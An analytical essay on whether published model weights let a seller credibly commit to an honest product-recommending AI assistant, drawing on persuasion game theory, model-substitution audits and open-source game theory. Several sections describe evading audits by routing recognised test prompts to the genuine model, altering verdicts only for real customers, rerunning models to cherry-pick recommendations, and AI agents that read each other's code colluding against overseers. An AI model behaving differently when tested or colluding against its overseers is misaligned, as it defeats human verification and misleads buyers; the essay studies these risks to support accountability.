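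Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to games with many leaders and followers. They found that if payoffs are generic, meaning that they contain no special coincidences, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise is close to equilibrium outcomes of games with small noise. The seller's best policy makes the buyer exactly indifferent, which is such a coincidence, so the result does not cover that case.

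In practice, a seller should be wary of that tie for the simpler reason that buyers only estimate q. Suppose they take their estimates at face value, and the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. If q is exactly 3/7, half of the buyers get an estimate above the limit and refuse to buy, so the purchase rate falls from 60% to 30%. If the seller instead sets q to 0.40, and the estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, almost every buyer follows the recommendation and the rate is about 58%. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about leaders who commit to a randomised strategy that followers know only from a limited number of observations. In some games, the commitment that would be ideal under perfect observation loses all its advantage.

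### Reading at a cost

Even with open weights, reading a policy takes time, expertise and computing power. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied what happens when the follower must pay to see the leader's move. In their main example, two lobbying groups spend money to win a favourable law, and the second can pay a small fee to find out how much the first has spent.

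If the first group's spending is predictable, the second group can work it out and has no reason to pay to see it. The first group knows that nobody will see its spending, so it spends what it would have if both had moved at the same time, and it loses the advantage of moving first, however small the fee is.

The first group would benefit from being unpredictable, because the second would then have something to learn. But it can't be unpredictable in this game. Its payoff is strictly concave in its spending, so one amount is always better than any mixture of amounts, and it always chooses that amount. In games with finitely many moves, the leader can be indifferent between two of them and randomise. Morgan and Várdy note that this restores the value of commitment when the cost of observation is low enough.

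The result changes if the second mover can see the outcome of the first mover's effort. The distance a long jumper reaches depends partly on luck, so a rival who correctly predicted the jumper's effort still learns something from seeing the distance. A second mover will therefore pay a small fee to see it, and commitment keeps its full value. An independent test of the product would be useful to the buyer for the same reason. Reading the policy, however, reveals only a choice that the buyer may already have worked out.

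Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, extended the result to many standard economic games, including competition over quantities and over prices. If the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's move, payoffs are the same as if the move were unobservable. They also found that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational, for example in quantal response equilibrium, where people choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, an earlier experiment by Morgan and Vardy found that commitment kept its value when observation costs were low and lost it when they were high.

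*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a similar choice. Bob selects a robot to act for him, and Alice can analyse it before they interact, for a fixed deduction from her payoff. She then learns either the probabilities with which it acts or, in a stronger version, exactly what it will do. Only the probabilities would help the buyer, because once the assistant has recommended a product, a prediction that it would do so adds nothing.

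### Why the buyer would not pay to read the best policy

Under the seller's best policy, a buyer who follows the recommendations is right 70% of the time, no more often than one who never buys. The buyer therefore gains nothing by reading the policy, even though the seller needs the buyer to read it.

Morgan and Vardy's concavity argument does not apply here, because the seller's payoff drops suddenly when q passes 3/7, but the conclusion still holds in the example for a different reason. If some buyers might read the policy, the seller has only two options worth considering: q = 3/7, which makes as many sales as readers will accept, and q = 1, which gives up on readers and sells to everyone else. A reader is right 70% of the time under either policy, and a buyer can do equally well without reading by always declining. Nobody therefore pays to read the policy, and the seller sells nothing.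 Randomising between the two policies does not help the seller.

The seller would do better if it could not take the buyer's whole gain from the recommendations. Suppose again that the only options are q = 0.40 and recommending everything, and that reading costs 0.01, or 1% of the value of a right decision. There is now an equilibrium in which the seller picks 0.40 in 97.5% of cases and buyers read the policy 42% of the time. Buyers who do not read it still follow the recommendations. The purchase rate is 58%, the same as if reading were free. With q = 0.40, following the recommendations is right 72% of the time, which leaves buyers enough gain to make reading worthwhile. A seller free to choose any q would raise it to 3/7 and remove that gain.

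Commitment can also survive if some buyers read the policy whether or not it benefits them, perhaps because their software does so automatically. Suppose the seller cannot tell which buyers these are. If everyone follows recommendations at q = 3/7, 60% of buyers purchase. If the seller recommends everything, it sells only to buyers who do not read the policy. So if at least 40% of buyers read it, the 3/7 policy is at least as profitable as recommending everything, and the other buyers can safely rely on the seller choosing it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a similar game between two firms, in which the leader gets the full benefit of moving first if the follower sees its move at least 75% of the time.

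### When the buyer is unsure about the seller

So far the buyer has known exactly what the seller wants and how it reasons. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that such certainty is rare. A follower usually has some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so seeing the leader's move is useful. In their analysis, this also means that commitment can be valuable.

Suppose a buyer believes that 30% of products are good, and that the assistant is 80% likely to be fully truthful and 20% likely to recommend everything. Without reading the policy, the buyer puts the chance that a recommended product is good at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 68%, and so buys whatever the assistant recommends. This is wrong only when the product is bad and the assistant recommends everything, which happens 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time, so the buyer is right 86% of the time. A buyer who reads the policy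 follows the assistant if it is truthful and is always right. If it recommends everything, the buyer ignores it, doesn't buy, and is right 70% of the time. On average, that buyer is right 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70% = 94% of the time. Reading the policy raises the chance of a right decision by 8 percentage points, so the buyer should be willing to pay up to 8% of the value of a right decision to read it.

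| Belief that the assistant is truthful | Right decisions without reading | Right decisions with reading | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 79% | 9 |
| 4/7, about 57% | 70% | 87% | 17 |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 8 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gain is largest at 4/7, where the buyer who hasn't read the policy is undecided about following it, and it disappears when the buyer is certain.

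These figures take the mix of the two kinds of assistant as given, but sellers might choose differently if buyers could read their policies. Suppose 80% of sellers always install a truthful assistant and the other 20% care only about sales. If nobody can read the policies, the sales-driven sellers recommend everything and sell to everyone, because buyers cannot tell them from the honest ones. If they committed to a policy, they could sell to at most 60% of buyers. A seller can therefore benefit from an unreadable policy if buyers already trust most assistants.

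If buyers can read a policy by giving up 0.01 of their payoff, there is an equilibrium in which 40% of them do. The sales-driven sellers then choose the 3/7 policy in seven cases out of eight and recommend everything in the eighth, which is just often enough to make reading worthwhile. These sellers' purchase rate falls from 100% to 60%, while buyers' average payoff rises from 0.86 to 0.93, net of what readers give up. Buyers who don't read the policy benefit as much as those who do.

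### When the buyer sees only how often the assistant recommends

Sometimes a buyer doesn't need the full policy. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies receivers who observe how often the sender uses each message but not which states lead to it. In the running example, the buyer might know from a reliable count that the assistant recommends 60% of products, but not which ones.

For this seller, it is enough that buyers can see the recommendation rate. If the rate were above 60%, buyers would be wrong to follow the recommendations, even if they included every good product. At exactly 60%, the seller sells to 60% of buyers whichever products it recommends, so it gains nothing by replacing good products with bad ones. Buyers can reasonably believe that the recommendations include every good product, and there is an equilibrium in which the seller achieves the full commitment outcome even though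 nobody has read the policy.

This works only because a sale is worth the same to the seller whatever the product's quality. If bad products are cheaper to make and so earn more per sale, a seller held to a 60% rate would recommend only bad products, which make up 70% of the total. The count would be the same, and a buyer who understood the seller's costs would ignore the recommendations. To persuade that buyer, the seller would have to show how often the assistant recommends bad products in particular.

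## What if the report does not always come straight from the published model?

Nobody can recall or alter published weights, but publishing them does not oblige the seller to use them. The seller can publish one model and run another, or run the published model and change some of its verdicts before the buyer sees them. The buyer then knows the published model's fixed policy, but the report they receive may not follow it.

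Buyers who run the published model themselves avoid this problem, because they choose the weights, prompt and settings, and depend on the seller only for information about the product. But large models are expensive to run. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the official guide for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, in which the smallest recommended setup for one common configuration has 16 specialised chips. Many people therefore send their requests to a company that hosts the model. Wu and colleagues point out that the model name such a service displays is only a claim. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists changes a host may make without changing the name, such as compressing the weights, training them further, rewriting prompts or passing requests to a related model.

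### Do hosts run the models they name?

When the weights are public, outsiders can check whether a host is serving the model it claims to serve by running the real model themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy and compared the replies character by character. Their test flags the host if its replies differ from the reference replies by more than the reference replies differ from one another, allowing for chance. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (each is one model offered by one host) for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed all their tests, though the paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.

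A host that fails this test may still be running the right model in an unusual way. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) instead tests which known model an endpoint most resembles. Models give characteristic one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound", and 40 answers are enough to pick the right model out of 94 about 92.5% of the time. In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and 92 matched their advertised model. One of the four exceptions served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Another was consistent with the advertised model running with its reasoning mode off, and two remained unexplained.

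Smaller differences were more common. Answers from 22 of the 96 endpoints differed measurably from those of other hosts of the same model, and 19 endpoints charged for more input text than their peers did for the same message. The extra charge suggests that the host added its own text or used a different conversation template.

Fraud may be more common where it saves more money. *KBF* (2026) checked eleven relay platforms, which resell access to other companies' models, and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of these were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive closed models in the sample. The other two were supposed to be the open-weight GLM-4.7. Every endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, passed.

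These tests can wrongly flag honest hosts. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several of them for comparing a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so that a legitimate change of settings looks like a substitution. According to figures that Parikh takes from *AgentProv* (2026), adding a system prompt led the test by Gao and colleagues to reject genuine models 67% of the time, and a rival test to reject them 53% of the time. But an added prompt could harm the buyer as much as a different model would if it raised the share of bad products recommended from 40% to 45%. A test that allows for added prompts is therefore less useful to this buyer, although it is fairer to hosts.

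A host can also use a cheaper model for only some requests, which can't be detected from a single reply. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by measuring how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model. It first adjusts for anything that shifts all the replies together, such as a different temperature, and then counts the replies that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged endpoints that used only the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the substitute answered 5%, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 96%, depending mainly on how similar the two models were. In the hardest case, an older release of the same model answered a quarter of the requests, and the test detected it only 7% of the time.

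All of this assumes that the host treats the tester like any other customer. Wu and colleagues describe a host that recognises likely test questions and sends them to the real model, and everything else to a cheaper one. No fixed, public set of questions can catch such a host. A seller is especially well placed to do this, because it may be able to distinguish a customer choosing a product from a researcher asking for the name of a sound.

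### When the policy binds only some of the time

Min (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, studies a sender whose announced policy binds only with some probability, written here as ρ. Otherwise, the sender picks the message freely after learning the state. The receiver knows ρ and the announced policy, but not whether the policy was binding when the message was sent. The model reduces to full commitment at ρ = 1 and to cheap talk at ρ = 0. Fréchette and colleagues suggest reading ρ instead as the probability that the sender is not an opportunistic type who would revise a message given the chance.

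Suppose the published assistant recommends every good product and a share x of bad ones. When the policy does not bind, the seller recommends everything. A bad product therefore gets "not recommended" only if the policy binds and the assistant rejects the product, which happens with probability ρ(1 − x). The buyer follows recommendations only if the overall share of bad products recommended is at most 3/7, so the probability of rejection must be at least 4/7:

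ρ(1 − x) ≥ 4/7

The seller can meet this condition by publishing a more truthful assistant. For example, if ρ is 0.8, the seller publishes an assistant that recommends 2/7 of bad products. The assistant's recommendations cover 0.8 × 2/7 = 22.9% of bad products, and the seller's free choices add 20%, for a total of 3/7. The purchase rate is 60%, the same as under full commitment.

| Binding probability ρ | Largest share of bad products the published assistant can recommend | Purchase rate with that assistant | Posterior if the seller publishes the 3/7 policy anyway |
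|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 36.5% | 60% | 46.9% |
| 0.8 | 28.6% | 60% | 44.1% |
| 4/7, about 0.571 | 0 | 60% | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | None is low enough | 0% | 37.5% |

At ρ = 4/7, the published assistant has to be completely truthful, and all the bad products recommended come from the seller's free choices. Below 4/7, the assistant can't be made any more truthful to offset those choices. If ρ is 0.5, the posterior after a recommendation is 46.2% even with a truthful assistant.

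Other messages would not help. When the policy doesn't bind, a seller with a bad product sends whatever message is most likely to sell it. So if any messages sell, the bad products sold with them make up at least 0.7 × (1 − ρ) of all products, and the good ones make up at most 0.3. The buyer needs at least as many good products as bad ones, so 0.3 ≥ 0.7 × (1 − ρ), which again gives ρ ≥ 4/7.

Sales thus fall from 60% to zero when ρ drops just below 4/7. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that such sudden drops can occur more generally when a sender commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability, and that the receiver can benefit when the sender's influence grows. The buyer in the example neither gains nor loses, since they are right 70% of the time on either side of 4/7. In a standard setting where the state and the action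 are both points on a scale, Min finds that the sender and the receiver can both do better under partial commitment than under cheap talk, and better still under full commitment.

The limit of 4/7 applies only to a seller who knows ρ and publishes a policy that allows for it. If the seller instead publishes an assistant that recommends 40% of bad products, buyers will follow its recommendations only if ρ is at least 20/21, or 95.2%. If sellers were like the hosts in Parikh's audit, and all four exceptions were cheats who recommended everything, ρ would be 92/96, or 95.8%, which is barely enough. But hosts are an imperfect guide to sellers, because a host that swaps in a cheaper model wants to save money and may not care which products its customers buy.

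A seller who does care can also choose which verdicts to alter. It gains nothing by altering verdicts on good products, because the 40% assistant already recommends them. To raise the share of bad products recommended above 3/7, it needs to change "not recommended" to "recommended" for only slightly more than 2% of all products. The lowest substitution rate in the *API-TAIL* tests was 5%, and those tests spread the substitutions randomly over requests. If the seller altered verdicts only for real customers, an auditor's sample would contain no altered verdicts.

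### Partial commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested these predictions on 384 New York University undergraduates. Each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, so a red ball corresponds to a good product. The sender first chose a reporting policy, which the receiver saw, then learned the colour and could privately revise the policy for that colour. The message came from the original policy with probability ρ, which was 20%, 80% or 100%, and otherwise from the revised one. Senders could send any message in three of the six versions, and only the true colour or a blank message in the other three. Participants kept the same role for 25 rounds, with partners reassigned at random, and the analysis uses the last ten rounds.

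Because a third of the balls were red, the threshold for ρ was 1/2 instead of 4/7. In theory, senders who can lie will therefore convey nothing when ρ is 20%, and the same amount of information when it is 80% or 100%. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideal receiver who knows the sender's full behaviour. A value of 0 means the messages are useless, and 1 means they reveal the colour.

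| Binding probability | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can only conceal: predicted | Senders can only conceal: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could lie, the results followed the predicted pattern, although senders conveyed less information than expected at the two higher levels of commitment. The results at 80% and 100% were statistically indistinguishable, so receivers lost little information when there was a one-in-five chance that the announced policy did not apply. Senders did use their chances to lie, since at 80% the correlation was 0.43 for the policies they announced and 0.02 for their revisions.

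Receivers took this into account. With full commitment, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often when the announced policy implied that red was more likely. When the policy had only a 20% chance of applying, the difference was 6 points.

In theory, the ability to lie makes no difference under full commitment. But in the experiment, the correlation was 0.77 when senders could only conceal and 0.34 when they could lie. If sellers behave like these students, a system that prevents false reports would help buyers even when the seller is bound to its policy.

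### Forwarding the better of two answers

A seller can also mislead the buyer using only genuine outputs of the published model. Suppose the model recommends each bad product with probability 3/7, and the seller runs it twice on every product and forwards a recommendation if either run produces one. If the runs are independent, both reject a bad product with probability 4/7 × 4/7 = 16/49. The seller therefore recommends bad products 33/49 of the time, or 67.3%. The posterior after a recommendation is

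0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 33/49) = 7/18, or 38.9%,

and a buyer who knows about the second run stops buying. A buyer who assumes there was only one run keeps following the recommendations and is right 53% of the time, compared with 70% for a buyer who never buys.

If buyers know that the seller runs the model twice, the seller can publish a stricter model. A model that recommends bad products 24.4% of the time in each run will recommend 3/7 of them at least once in two runs, which restores the 60% purchase rate. The seller can also do this when buyers don't know the number of runs but know how likely each number is. If half of sellers run the model once and half run it twice, the published model should recommend bad products 32% of the time. Arieli and Stewart take this approach, with a sender who uses a stricter test to offset hidden repetition.

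Running a model again can cost a fraction of a cent, so the number of runs may be large and hard to guess. A seller that runs the model 100 times per product would need a model that recommends a given bad product in only 0.56% of runs. If the seller then ran that model 200 times per product, it would again recommend 33/49 of bad products and lose the informed buyers.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who is committed to only part of the process. The sender chooses one experiment in public, and the receiver sees its design and result. The sender may then run more experiments in private, up to a limit that only the sender knows, and reveal whichever results it likes. Their motivating example is the drug industry, where companies register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. A legal duty to report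 does not ensure that results appear on time. A study cited in the paper found that only 40.9% of the 4,209 trials that had to submit results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

In this model, private experiments need not hurt the seller in the running example. If the public result is "recommended", the buyer already buys. If it is "not recommended", the product is certainly bad, and no genuine evidence can show otherwise. The seller therefore has nothing to gain from further tests, and there is an equilibrium with a 60% purchase rate. Dai and colleagues confirm this for the prosecutor and judge the example is based on. The two-run seller, by contrast, loses its customers because the buyer never sees the first result.

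Private experiments can do harm when the seller wants more than a simple purchase. Adapting one of their examples, suppose 20% of products are good and the seller wants to sell as many units as possible. The buyer orders nothing if the probability that the product is good is below 1/3, two units if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and three if it is at least 2/3. With full commitment, the seller's best test either proves that the product is bad or raises the buyer's probability that it is good to exactly 1/3, in which case the buyer orders two units.

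Now suppose half of sellers can run one more test in private. After a favourable public result, such a seller runs a conclusive test and reveals the result only if the product is good, which raises the buyer's order from two units to three. Half of the good products now come with a second result, so when a buyer sees none, the probability that the product is good falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and the buyer orders nothing. The full-commitment outcome therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

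Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender could not do better by revealing any state that the belief leaves possible. The belief of 1/3 is not credible, because a seller with a good product would rather prove that it is good. Suppose the possible states and actions have a natural order. Then the sender can get the full-commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about the number of extra experiments, only if every belief that the best policy produces is credible. The problem arises only if the receiver is uncertain about that number. If the buyer knows that the seller can run exactly five more tests, the seller can run five uninformative ones and show all the results, proving that it has hidden nothing.

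### Can a rerun turn a recommendation into evidence?

Arieli and Stewart are more optimistic about a sender who makes no public commitment. They conclude that it can match the full-commitment payoff if it can hide results but not fabricate them, can always run at least one experiment, and faces a receiver who can punish it, for example by declining to buy.

The two papers differ partly in what they let the receiver believe after a surprise. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, a receiver who did not expect conclusive proof of quality can disregard it, so the sender is not tempted to produce it. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept such proof. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, they need a stronger condition, which is equivalent to credible beliefs when the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action. The running example meets that condition, so the disagreement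 does not affect it.

In the example, it does matter that the sender can always run an experiment. Suppose 1% of sellers have no result to show. If buyers purchased without seeing a result, every seller with a bad result would hide it, so buyers must refuse to buy when they see none. Good products without a result then go unsold, and the seller falls slightly short of the full-commitment payoff. The best possible purchase rate drops from 60% to 59.4%.

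A public model could help a seller show that it has not fabricated a recommendation. Along with the word "recommended", the seller can supply the full input, the settings and the seed, which is the number that determines the software's random choices. The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, can then run the published model with them and check that it gives the same verdict. Rounding differences between computers would cause some false mismatches, and the method would not work if the seller had to keep the input secret.

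A successful rerun shows that the model can produce the verdict, but not how many other seeds the seller tried. The recommendation is then evidence of the kind that Arieli and Stewart assume, and its value depends on what the buyer believes about the number of attempts. The seller could remove this doubt by giving up the choice of seed. For example, it could announce in advance that each product's seed will combine the serial number with the result of a public lottery, drawn after the seller has registered the product and its input. Each product would then have only one valid run, which the buyer could check. The seller would still choose what evidence goes in the input.

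## When can a reader of source code tell what a program will report?

The easiest reporting policy to read is one that the seller writes as an ordinary program. Suppose other software has already established whether the product is good, and the assistant only turns that finding into a message. The seller's best policy then takes five lines of the programming language Python:

```
def report(quality, r):
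    if quality == "good" or r < 3:
        return "recommended"
    else:
        return "not recommended"
```

Here r is a whole number from 0 to 6 that the software draws at random. A buyer can check this program completely, because two qualities and seven values of r make only 14 cases. The program recommends a good product for all seven values of r and a bad one for three of them. Nothing else, such as the price or the buyer's identity, can affect the message.

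A reader of the code can therefore tell that the assistant recommends a bad product whenever r is below 3, but not that this happens 3/7 of the time, because that depends on where r comes from. Suppose the software draws a random number from 0 to 255, divides it by 7 and uses the remainder as r. Because 256 is not a multiple of 7, 37 of the possible numbers give each remainder from 0 to 3, and 36 give each remainder from 4 to 6. The assistant then recommends 111/256 of bad products, or 43.4%. That is above the limit of 42.9%, so a buyer who traces r to its source stops buying.

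A dishonest seller could also choose r. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, give the example of a decision that depends on a coin weighted to land heads 99 times out of 100. Nobody can show that a particular result of tails was improper, so a corrupt official can announce tails. Kroll adds, in an article for a London School of Economics blog, that a reader can confirm that lottery software calls for a random draw but cannot reproduce the draw that picked the winner. A seed drawn by public lottery, as described earlier, would solve both problems. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining several sources of randomness, possibly including a number supplied by the person the decision affects.

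### Programs that read each other

A buyer could also use software to read the seller's program and follow its recommendations only if it recommends at most 3/7 of bad products. Game theorists have studied programs that respond to each other's code since at least 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and chooses a move. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. The field is now called open-source game theory.

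Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

| Your move | Your payoff if the other player cooperates | Your payoff if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting always gives a player a higher score, so in the ordinary game both players defect and earn 0. Tennenholtz's solution was a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 0, so neither player gains by switching.

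CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against a copy of itself with an extra space in the code. FairBot, which six researchers described in 2014, responds to what the other program does. It cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) explains why they nevertheless cooperate. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

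1. Suppose a proof of φ exists. Each FairBot searches all possible proofs, so it would eventually find this one and cooperate.
2. So if φ is provable, φ is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can itself prove the statement "if φ is provable, then φ".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" can also prove φ.
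4. A proof of φ therefore exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

The surprising third step works because a system usually cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable. If φ were "0 = 1", proving "if φ is provable, then φ" would amount to proving that the system is free of contradictions, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind cannot do. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

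To use this method, a program needs the complete code that the other player will run, an exact mathematical definition of what each instruction does, and enough computing power to search for proofs. The original FairBot searches without limit. A later version searches only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough, but Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues call even the limited search impractical to run, so they prove what the programs would do instead of running them. A program can also run the other program's code and respond to the result. To stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, each occasionally acts without simulating.

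The buyer's software has an easier task than FairBot. The seller's program does not read the buyer's, so there is no circularity, and a proof about the five-line program has to cover only 14 cases.

### When a proof is out of reach

A program that has another program's complete code may still fail to find a proof of something true about it. Duclaux and colleagues show this by settling an open question about two programs with the same limit on proof length. DupocBot, a version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects.

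Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates while CupodBot in fact defected, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns −1. CupodBot has DupocBot's entire code, but no proof that DupocBot will defect is short enough for it to find.

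A buyer should therefore ask for proof that a policy is acceptable and decline without it, because a buyer who declines only when there is proof of a problem can be exploited.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code over about two months.

### How much does a program need to know about the other?

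Duclaux and colleagues list model weights among the possible programs in this theory, alongside software code, company bylaws and constitutions. They recognise that players rarely see each other's programs in full. In their model of partial transparency, a program's input is a set of probabilities for which program it is facing, not the other program's code.

The study tested eight short programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. A program cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least a set level, called its caution. Transparency runs from 0, where the program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, to 1, where it knows exactly. One kind of signal was based on how similarly programs behave, and the other on how similar their code is. For each kind, the study covered 101 levels of transparency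 and nine of caution. It found the equilibria in each case and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

With full transparency, the game had some equilibria in which both players always cooperated, some in which both always defected, and one with partial cooperation. Every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

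With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8 and with signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency. These results assume an answer to an unsolved question about proof lengths. With the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

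The researchers see this partly as a warning, because AI agents that can read each other might cooperate against the people overseeing them. But the experiment leaves out a buyer's main difficulty with weights, which is that someone who has downloaded a model knows exactly which model it is but may not know what it does. The players in the experiment know all eight programs in advance and are unsure only which one they face. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their "toy programs" and large neural networks.

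They also prove a theorem that applies more widely. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then the equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so reading the programs does not change them. This is similar to the earlier argument about an unread policy. The theorem also applies to a player who has only tested the other's program on certain inputs, if that program can recognise an input that differs from those tested.

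### Can language models read programs?

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, doubt that AI agents can use each other's weights, and call neural policies "incomprehensible to other agents". Feeding one network's weights into another would take an enormous amount of computation, and it is unclear how the second network should interpret them, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. A version of CliqueBot that compared weights would therefore defect against a network that differed from its own only by such a swap, even though the two behave identically.

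Their solution is to have agents write their policies as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and repeatedly revises its own agent's code, guided by the payoffs and automated tests. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food on a grid. The two papers' claims about weights can both be true, because weights fix what a network computes even if no other agent can read them.

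Language models read code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict, from the code alone, whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
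|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, told to reason step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), told to reason step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy when the names in the code were scrambled, so they were following its logic and not just the names. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But programs that use randomness were significantly harder to predict, and the seller's best policy uses randomness. The models also only had to answer yes or no, whereas the buyer must tell a 40% recommendation rate from a 45% one.

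Average accuracy may also overstate how well a model would protect a buyer, because nobody wrote these 239 programs to mislead it. A seller could try many programs on the same model and publish one that it misjudges. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and told some of them to deceive where it helped. These agents wrote misleading programs but did not substantially outscore their opponents. However, the agents played ten rounds and could study the opponent's last program before writing their next, while a buyer making a single purchase could not adapt in this way.

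### What Rice's theorem rules out

No reader, human or machine, can have a method that works on every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever recommends a bad product. Suppose one could. For any program Q, we could write an assistant that first runs Q and then, if Q finishes, recommends every product. This assistant recommends bad products if and only if Q finishes, so the algorithm could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

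The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, as the 14 cases show. FairBot is consistent with it because FairBot defects when it finds no proof, which means it defects against some programs that would have cooperated. The theorem does not apply to a program that always stops within a fixed number of steps and has a finite set of possible inputs, because a reader could in principle try every input. A neural network with limits on the length of its input and output is such a program, so the obstacle to computing its policy from the weights is the amount of computation required.

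A seller who wants buyers to trust a program can make the program easy to check. Kroll and colleagues describe "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that the buyer's computer checks before running the program. The seller has to find the proof, which is hard, but the buyer does not need to understand the code. The aviation industry uses related methods, and researchers have verified entire operating systems.

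Such a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. A proof that the five-line program recommends 3/7 of bad products would assume that all seven values of r are equally likely and that the software has judged each product correctly.

### Is publishing the code enough, or even necessary?

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated decision process is fair. It can be insufficient because experts miss errors. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that affected most internet users, came from a common programming error in public code and went unnoticed for two years. The same code can also behave differently depending on the other software installed with it, and people can still doubt that the published rule produced the decision in their own case.

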